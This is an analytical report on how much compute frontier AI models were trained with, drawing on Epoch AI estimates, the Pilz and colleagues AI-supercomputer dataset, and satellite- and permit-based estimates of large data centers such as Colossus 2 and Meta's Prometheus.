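OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

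OpenAI has published no figures for either model, so the argument relies on a change in how developers train models. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones.

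This explains how OpenAI could have built a better model with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't use more because it lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have required more experiments and more training problems than OpenAI had, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thought OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

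The argument is plausible, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the factor of ten comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. The argument also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, which names Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as examples. Compute for the largest runs still grew about fivefold a year, but the models with the most compute were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors. The growth rate for the largest models therefore doesn't describe the models that most people were using. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio,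 Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial runs still help.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. It cited an estimate that developers were multiplying the compute for reasoning training by 10 every four months. When post-training is 1% of total compute, a tenfold increase barely changes the total. Once post-training approaches the size of pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total several times over. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such growth could continue for not much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

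Budgets have grown fast enough to permit a return to the old trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates would let the two companies' compute grow roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year. But the spending also pays for serving users, and the largest single training run may not keep its share.

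Training time is a firmer limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in training compute since 2020 at 4.8 times a year and attributes about a third of it to longer runs. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall to about 2.8 times a year. But the article also says that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which would account for only a fifth of the growth. By that figure, growth without longer runs would be 3.4 times a year. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by training one model across several clusters, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

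Money may later limit the growth of training compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's spending projections into FLOP, assuming that the price of computing continues to fall as it did from 2018 to 2025. They project that the company's research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slow.

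### What counts as training

Reinforcement learning makes both estimation methods less reliable. The model is trained on answers it generates. Generating an answer requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes more. Developers may discard some of the answers, and they rarely publish how many tokens the model generated, so outsiders usually lack the numbers needed to count the operations.

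The hardware method can overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because chips that generate text often wait for memory and can run far below the utilization that analysts assume for training. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 chips to generate answers and 768 to update the model. Assuming 30% to 50% utilization for all 4,864 chips would probably overstate the amount of computation.

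If a developer uses a large model to write synthetic training data for a small one, the small model's training compute could include the compute used to write that data, or even the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI leaves open which definition to use. The choice makes no difference for MAI-Base-1, because Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to filter out any it had collected by accident. For many other models, outsiders don't know how much synthetic data the developer used.

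Epoch AI's training compute figures include the compute of any pre-trained model that a developer builds on, and its database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital to the Act, this total covers all activities meant to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

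The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe the same two methods that outsiders use to estimate training compute. Developers can multiply the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilization, or they can count operations, which for language models come to approximately six per parameter per training token. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53, also from 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it.

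Developers can accurately calculate the compute used in a training run from their logs, but outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and found another 22 that were probably below it but might not be.

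## Public reports of AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

The hardware method of estimating training compute starts from the number of chips a developer used. Most public chip counts for 2019 to early 2025 come from announcements by the supercomputers' owners. In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, compiled largely from such announcements. They found that the leading machines' peak speed had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, their hardware cost by 1.9 and their power by 2.0. They also estimated that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the results depend on which machines are missing.

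### How the team found the machines

The team ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, from which GPT-4o extracted each machine's name and chip count. After the team removed duplicates, about 2,500 candidates remained, and people checked these by hand. The team took other entries from the Top500 list of supercomputers, MLPerf results, papers about AI models and a marketplace for rented GPUs. Two analysts also searched Chinese-language sources.

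Pilz and colleagues counted a machine only if it stood on one contiguous campus. They considered three other rules. Counting only the chips in a single building would split clusters that span neighbouring buildings. Using a fixed distance, such as two miles, would require exact locations, which the team seldom had. Counting any set of chips that can train one model together would require details of the network, which owners almost never publish. The team therefore included machines whose networks may be too slow for large training runs, arguing that an owner can upgrade the network for about 10% to 20% of the machine's total cost.

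To be included, a machine also needed at least 1% of the peak speed of the fastest machine known when it opened. This threshold was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A cluster of 1,500 H100s would have qualified in June 2024 but not in March 2025, so the number of new entries per year doesn't show how many clusters companies built.

The raw dataset had 825 entries. The team removed 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were only planned. Of the remaining 470, 389 opened in 2019 or later. The growth rates come from the 57 of these that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they opened.

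Owners rarely say when a machine began operating, so its recorded opening date is usually the date of the first report that it existed. Pilz and colleagues expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. A constant delay would shift the trend line without changing its slope.

### From Summit to Colossus

The table shows the fastest known machine at several dates. The costs are in 2025 dollars and cover the computing hardware but not the buildings.

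| Date | Fastest machine in 16-bit | Chips | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,648 V100s | 3.46 × 10^18 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | 108,000 Sunway processors | 5.95 × 10^18 | n/a | n/a |
| June 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 37,632 AMD MI250Xs | 1.44 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $600 million |
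| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,576 H100s | 2.43 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 1.98 × 10^20 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Summit and Frontier are US government machines for scientific research. OceanLight is a doubtful entry because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs, and the team was unsure whether to count them as AI chips. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second, which is ten times too high. Its 27,648 V100s, at 125 trillion operations per second each, come to 3.46 × 10^18.

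Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster is missing from the table because its 25,000 A100s had a 16-bit peak of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of Frontier's. However, Epoch AI's dataset ranks machines by the fastest format their chips support, which put Frontier second when it opened in May 2022, with 92% of the speed of the "Microsoft GPT-4 cluster". The 25,000 A100s reach 1.56 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit, while Frontier's chips are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 16-bit, Frontier had the higher peak speed for that kind of work.

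The ranking also implies that the GPT-4 cluster was running by May 2022, ten months before OpenAI released the model. Pilz and colleagues think the cluster was probably a Microsoft machine in Iowa that a 2023 news report described.

Frontier's size in H100-equivalents also depends on the number format. The paper's list of leading machines gives 14,566, based on the H100's 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI's dataset gives 7,283, based on the H100's 8-bit speed.

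Meta's 2024 cluster had about as many chips as GPT-4's but 3.1 times the peak 16-bit performance. xAI made a much larger jump when it launched Colossus in August 2024. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts the leading cluster at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. According to a summary of the study by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, several companies deployed machines of more than 100,000 chips that year. By March 2025, xAI had expanded Colossus to 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

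Epoch AI says Colossus could train GPT-3, the 2020 model that originally took two weeks to train, in under two hours. The formula for training compute supports this, giving about an hour for 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit precision.

### Growth rates

The next table gives annual growth factors from 2019 to March 2025, with 90% confidence intervals. The best-format row uses each machine's highest speed across 32-, 16- and 8-bit arithmetic.

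| Measure | All leading machines | Leading company machines |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| Peak speed, 8-bit (from July 2021) | 2.60 (2.31–2.93) | 3.17 (2.78–3.61) |
| Peak speed, best format | 2.55 (2.34–2.78) | 3.00 (2.76–3.27) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
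| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| Power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 2.16 (1.98–2.35) |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 1.27 (1.23–1.31) |

The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they contributed equally to the overall growth of about 2.5 times a year. Speed per chip rose faster than the 1.38 times a year that the team cites for AI chips in general, probably because the owners of leading machines buy the newest chips. Energy efficiency rose mainly because of new chips, while better cooling and power supply improved it by less than 5% a year.

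Leading government and university machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6 to 2.2), compared with 2.7 for company machines. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's speed in March 2025.

The record grew more slowly than the headline rate. Colossus had 57 times Summit's 16-bit peak, which is growth of 1.9 times a year from January 2019 to March 2025. Summit isn't among the 57 machines in the regression because it opened in 2018. It still held the record in mid-2020, so every machine that entered the top ten before then was smaller, and the trend line starts well below it. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 far above the later trend. They can't tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset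 is missing larger ones from the years in between.

The record also grew unevenly, rising 1.7-fold in the two years to June 2024 and then eightfold in nine months. A rate of 2.5 times a year fairly describes growth across successive machines near the top, but it would have poorly predicted the size of the largest one a year ahead.

The team extended the trends from Colossus to June 2030 and projected a machine with 2 million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expected power to be the main obstacle and thought companies might respond by training one model across several sites. The same trend gives about 1 million H100e by late November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at that time was nearly 50% higher, but it covers a whole site, which may not be a single cluster.

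### Why the number format matters for company machines

For all leading machines, the three measures of peak speed give almost the same growth rate: 2.54, 2.60 and 2.55 times a year. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because switching from 16-bit to the best format causes two changes that cancel out. Growth in speed per chip rises from 1.60 to 1.77 times a year, as expected from the move to 8-bit. But growth in the number of chips falls from 1.60 to 1.46, because ranking by best format puts a somewhat different set of machines in the top ten.

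For company machines, the number of chips grew about 1.8 times a year on either measure, so the faster 8-bit arithmetic adds its full effect to total growth, which rises from 2.69 to 3.00 times a year. A simple calculation gives nearly the same increase. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the H100s that companies used in 2025 but doesn't speed up the V100s they used in 2019. One doubling spread over six years adds about 12% a year, and 2.69 × 1.12 is 3.01.

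The 8-bit rate of 3.17 isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it starts only in July 2021, when at least 50 machines in the dataset supported 8-bit arithmetic.

### Comparison with training runs

Training compute for the ten largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024 (3.6 to 4.9), well above the 2.5 for leading machines. To reconcile the two, Pilz and colleagues looked only at company machines, since companies carried out the vast majority of training runs. They used the best format, because the database of AI models doesn't record which format a run used. They also allowed for longer training runs, which had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year:

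1.83 (number of chips) × 1.65 (speed per chip) × 1.4 (run length) ≈ 4.2

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 42% of this growth, speed per chip for 35% and run length for 23%. The product of these three factors depends on the choice of machines and number format. In 16-bit, it would be 3.6 for all leading machines, at the bottom of the range for training compute, and 3.8 for company machines alone.

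The team also made a more direct comparison, using the formula for training compute to calculate the machine speed that each of the largest training runs needed, assuming 40% utilization. Where a developer had not published the length of a run, the team estimated it from the trend in other runs. The required speed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the speed of leading company machines grew by a factor of 3.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the team concluded that growth in machine speed was consistent with growth in training compute.

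That conclusion is reasonable but weak. With so few machines and such rough estimates of training compute, the test could easily miss a real difference, and annual growth of 3.4 times rather than 3.0 compounds to a 2.1-fold difference over six years. The assumed 40% utilization doesn't affect the growth rate as long as true utilization stayed constant. However, the comparison often applies it to 8-bit peak speeds. A run that reaches 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak uses only 20% of its 8-bit peak, so it needs a machine with twice the 8-bit speed that the formula gives. Correcting for this would raise the requirement for recent 16-bit runs but not for early runs on V100s, which would widen the gap between the two growth rates.

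Pilz and colleagues also say that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. GPT-4's figures don't fit this. A run of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days requires a peak speed of 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 40% utilization. Microsoft's cluster had 2.4 times that speed in 8-bit and only 1.2 times in 16-bit. The tenfold margin may describe typical runs among the largest, but OpenAI appears to have used the whole cluster for GPT-4.

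### Where the cost and power figures come from

Few owners publish what a machine cost or how much power it needs. In Epoch AI's current version of the dataset, 28 of 482 records include a reported cost and 80 include reported power. The team calculated most of the rest. For power, they used

power = chip's rated power × number of chips × overhead × PUE

The overhead covers CPUs, network switches and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computers, and the rest goes mostly to cooling and power conversion. The study uses an overhead of 2.03, based on the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server, and a PUE that falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so for Colossus the formula gives

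700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

which the paper rounds to 300. Epoch AI later lowered the overhead to 1.82, which reduces the estimate to 280 megawatts. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supercomputers*, the dataset's web page, use this lower figure. The machine itself had not changed.

With the revised overhead, the formula gives 40.07 megawatts for Frontier, almost exactly the reported 40. Across all the machines with both figures, reported and calculated power have a correlation of 0.97, but the machines differ so much in size that the correlation would be high even if individual estimates were off by tens of percent. Reported figures are also inconsistent, since only some include cooling. The Top500 list gives average power during a test, which the team multiplied by 1.5 to estimate the peak.

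The cost formula is

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of each server, 1.23 covers the network between servers, and 0.85 reflects an assumed bulk discount of 15%. For Colossus, $7 billion works out to $35,000 per installed chip, which implies a price of about $20,000 for the chip alone.

Cost estimates are much less reliable than power estimates. For Frontier, the formula gives $967 million, 56% more than the reported cost of $620 million in 2025 dollars. The formula may work better for company machines, because national laboratories often get larger discounts than companies, but almost all the reported costs available to check it come from public projects. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of 3 of their estimate in 90% of cases. Their web page lists Frontier's cost as $200 million, which conflicts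 with the $600 million in the paper and appears to be a mistake.

Most of the cost and power values are calculated from chip counts, list prices and rated power, so their trends are not independent evidence of growth. They would not show, for example, that large buyers had begun to negotiate much bigger discounts.

### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues checked their dataset's coverage against public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made by early 2025. These estimates are rough.

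| Chip | Estimated production | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | 0% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 (for China) | Over 200,000 | Under 1.5% |

Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers and benefit from publicity about large installations. Google uses its TPUs itself and has less reason to describe them. Coverage also varies by owner: 43% of Meta's H100s, 14–25% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's.

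The missing Google data is the most serious gap for the growth rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Google held the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and that TPUs provided nearly 4 million of that. The dataset contains only about 95,000 TPUs. In several of these years, Google could have had top-ten machines that the team didn't know about.

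The team also checked whether the dataset includes the machines behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a confirmed or plausible match for 12 runs. For three of the 12, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the only evidence for the machine was the report of the training run itself. Another three matches are unconfirmed. Of the remaining six, three are Llama models, each of which Meta trained on one of two clusters. The team found no match for the three Claude models on the list, and only one of OpenAI's four models, GPT-4, had a match.

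IDC, a market research firm, publishes annual estimates of China's total 16-bit capacity. The dataset covered between 10% and 20% of that total from 2020 to 2024. During 2024, Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. Half of the apparent growth that year therefore came from the team finding a larger share of the machines. Adding up the dataset's machines is not a reliable way to measure how fast a country's capacity, or the world's, is growing.

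### Which results hold up

The confidence intervals reflect how much the 57 machines scatter around the trend line, but don't account for machines the team never found. If the dataset had always understated the speed of the largest machines by the same proportion, the growth rate would still be right. If coverage got worse over time, the rate would be too low. This is the more likely error, because many of the largest machines in 2019 belonged to government laboratories, which publish more than companies. For example, if the team knew the true leaders in 2019 but by 2025 was finding only machines half as fast as the real leaders, true growth would have been 2.8 times a year instead of 2.5. That is just outside the published interval, but it would not change the general picture.

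The best-supported finding is that ownership shifted from public to private. Companies' share of the capacity in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may have been larger, since companies disclose less about their machines than public owners do.

The United States also leads in both 16-bit speed and H100e, but by different amounts. In March 2025 it had about 75% of the 16-bit capacity in the dataset, and China had about 15%. The US machines had 4.8 times the combined 16-bit speed of the Chinese ones, but 7.7 times as many H100e (850,000 against 110,000). The H100e ratio is larger probably because many Chinese machines use chips that gain little from 8-bit arithmetic, or have no recorded 8-bit speed. The paper states that US capacity was "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither ratio.

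Two later estimates based on other evidence support the ranking. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, but this figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

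Other patterns in the dataset are much less certain. China's share appears to have risen to about 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real or resulted from poor coverage. They decided not to analyse the shares of individual companies or chip types because coverage differs too much between them.

### Why the Top500 could not serve

The Top500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993, but it is a poor guide to how fast they can train AI models. It ranks them by LINPACK, a test that solves large systems of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train AI models in 16-bit or less. Microsoft's Eagle, which has Nvidia GPUs, scores 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s on LINPACK, and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, scores 4.4 × 10^17. Eagle's lead is much larger in 8-bit arithmetic, where it is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku.

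Submitting a machine to the list is also voluntary. Running LINPACK takes up a machine and its engineers when they could be doing paid work, and cloud companies prefer not to reveal details of their largest clusters to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, after the US government had sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing organisations. The list was therefore least complete when companies began to build the largest machines.

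The speed of the fastest machine on the Top500 list grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, far more slowly than that of the leading AI machines since 2019. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to chips designed for AI and to faster growth in spending. They still found the list useful for counting chips, because many entries give a machine's total number of GPU cores, which can be divided by the number of cores per GPU to get the number of GPUs.

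### What has happened to the dataset

Epoch AI maintained the dataset after the study and renamed it from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters", because many of the machines do work unrelated to AI or lack the network that large training runs need. It also replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one of 1,000 H100e for machines that opened after 2024. A cluster gets a new entry when its owner expands it by more than 20%, so Colossus appears more than once.

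Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese machines in the public version of the dataset and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have from 9,500 to 15,000. This is meant to protect Epoch AI's sources, since Chinese owners had reportedly become less open after American think tanks drew attention to their machines. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the dataset, with entries up to July 2025, and treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

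The dataset also lists planned machines, but many of these entries are rough guesses based on a stated power capacity and a completion year. Plans that specify the chips can be more informative. For example, the entry for the expansion of Colossus 2 used an assumed 550,000 chips and 1.4 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimates for the site in late 2026.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now describes the dataset as deprecated. It refers readers to the chip import records for national shares and, for individual sites, to a database of AI data centers that Epoch AI (2025) launched that November. That database uses satellite images and permits as well as announcements. *Largest AI Data Center* uses it to estimate that the record for a single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024. When Epoch AI varied the underlying estimates to allow for their uncertainty, the rate ranged from 2.3 to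 5.1, so the new data are consistent with continued growth of 2.5 times a year.

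## Satellite images, permits and power: the largest sites since 2024

Satellite images provide some of the information about Google's TPU sites that public reports leave out. According to Epoch AI, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had the computing capacity of about 80,000 H100s by August 2024. That is more than three times the capacity of the fastest machine that Pilz and colleagues list for June 2024, although Google's chips may not have formed a single cluster.

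Epoch AI launched its database of individual sites, Frontier Data Centers, in November 2025. It initially covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 2026 the database, now called AI Data Centers, covered 99 sites with an estimated 46% of world capacity (90% range: 30% to 79%).

### From a satellite image to a chip count

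Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find and measure a site. They learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for buildings with three features that warehouses lack: large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In this way they found a group of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and confirmed it by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

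The next step is to estimate IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Staff count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

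total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE (PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

An image of one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

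Few estimates are that close. Cooling products with the same visible features can have half or twice the capacity the model predicts, depending on how operators run them. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI's staff had tuned the model using the same figures. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When the staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

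Permits and company statements provide a check. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install far fewer. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

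If the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips, Epoch AI multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed. Usually it has to work backwards from power:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the rest of each server, and the IT overhead of 1.14 covers the remaining computer equipment. Epoch AI chooses the chip type based on which chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter. It estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 471 megawatts of IT power in August 2026 and assumed the chips were B300s. Each B300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts including the overheads, so the site could run about 212,000 of them, or 536,000 H100e.

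Dating each stage of construction takes repeated images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and commercial images show the generators and cooling units. The staff judge whether a finished building is running by looking for moving fans, water vapour and parked cars. Without these signs, they use rules of thumb, such as assuming that an Amazon building starts up five months after its roof is complete.

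Other researchers can check the arithmetic more easily than how the images were interpreted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

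### Colossus 2, stage by stage

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is one of the best-documented sites because its owner, SpaceX, described its chips in an S-1 filing, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI combined the filing with images of the site and of the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi that power it.

| Date | What the images and filing indicate | IT power | H100e |
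|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; turbines not fully connected | n/a | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines connected; first 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | First array of dry coolers running; another 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and turbines for about 900 MW; another 220,000 GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

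The filing says the first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and adds the other computer equipment:

210 megawatts × 1.14 ≈ 239 megawatts

At 2.53 H100e each, the 110,000 processors come to 278,000 H100e.

The chillers visible in September could support about 200 megawatts, close to the 210 megawatts in the filing, so two separate kinds of evidence agree for October.

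The evidence for June is weaker. The filing describes the last 220,000 chips as the "next phase of expansion", so it shows only what SpaceX planned. Epoch AI inferred from the site's cooling and turbines that SpaceX had carried out the plan, although the estimated capacity of each was somewhat below the 946 megawatts in the table. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, Colossus 2 had no grid power, so the turbines limited how much it could run.

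SpaceX later put its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in its second-quarter report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. This figure broadly supports the total. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at that time add up to 1.29 gigawatts of IT power. In November 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, adding about 145,000 B300s to the count.

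In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. But Epoch AI published a satellite image and estimated that the site had cooling for only about 350 megawatts, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported.

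SpaceX's filing supports Epoch AI. The first two clusters together have 430 megawatts of server power, less than half of what Musk claimed, and Epoch AI dates the second cluster to April. Musk may have been counting equipment that the company had ordered but not yet installed. Even the 350 megawatts was more than the chips needed in January, when only 239 megawatts of IT power was running, according to Epoch AI's timeline. SpaceX was installing cooling for the second cluster months before it switched the chips on.

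### The record sites and their revised dates

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of the sites that had each been the largest at some point since August 2024 and those it expected to become the largest next. The table gives its estimates from that month.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100e | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 | Observed |
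| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | Observed |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | Observed |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 | Observed |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 | Observed |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | Observed |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 | Observed |
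| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | Observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | Observed |
| June 21, 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 820,000 | Projected |
| July 1, 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 | Projected |

Epoch AI has since withdrawn both of Prometheus's records. Meta put many of the chips there in large weatherproof tents, which go up much faster than ordinary buildings. According to the revised timeline in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), five tents looked structurally complete in May but were not operating, and the site had only 419,000 H100e from January until the summer. New Carlisle therefore held the record from December 2025 until Colossus 2 passed it in June.

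For record sites, Epoch AI had expected 80% of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and 80% of its dates to be within three months. The May figure for Prometheus was too high by a factor of 1.8, and the site was not due to reach that capacity until the end of November.

An infrared drone video from August 31 gave better evidence of what was running at Prometheus. The roof vents of four of the six tents (67%) glowed with heat. The video also suggested that turbines with 139 of the neighbouring power plant's 200 megawatts of capacity (69%) were running. Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site to 536,000 H100e.

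Epoch AI now dates Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e to June 15, two weeks earlier than it had projected, and has moved New Carlisle's next expansion from June to October. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates the October date using the five-month rule for roofs, plus four months because the latest high-resolution image, from June 3, still showed unfinished generators and cooling.

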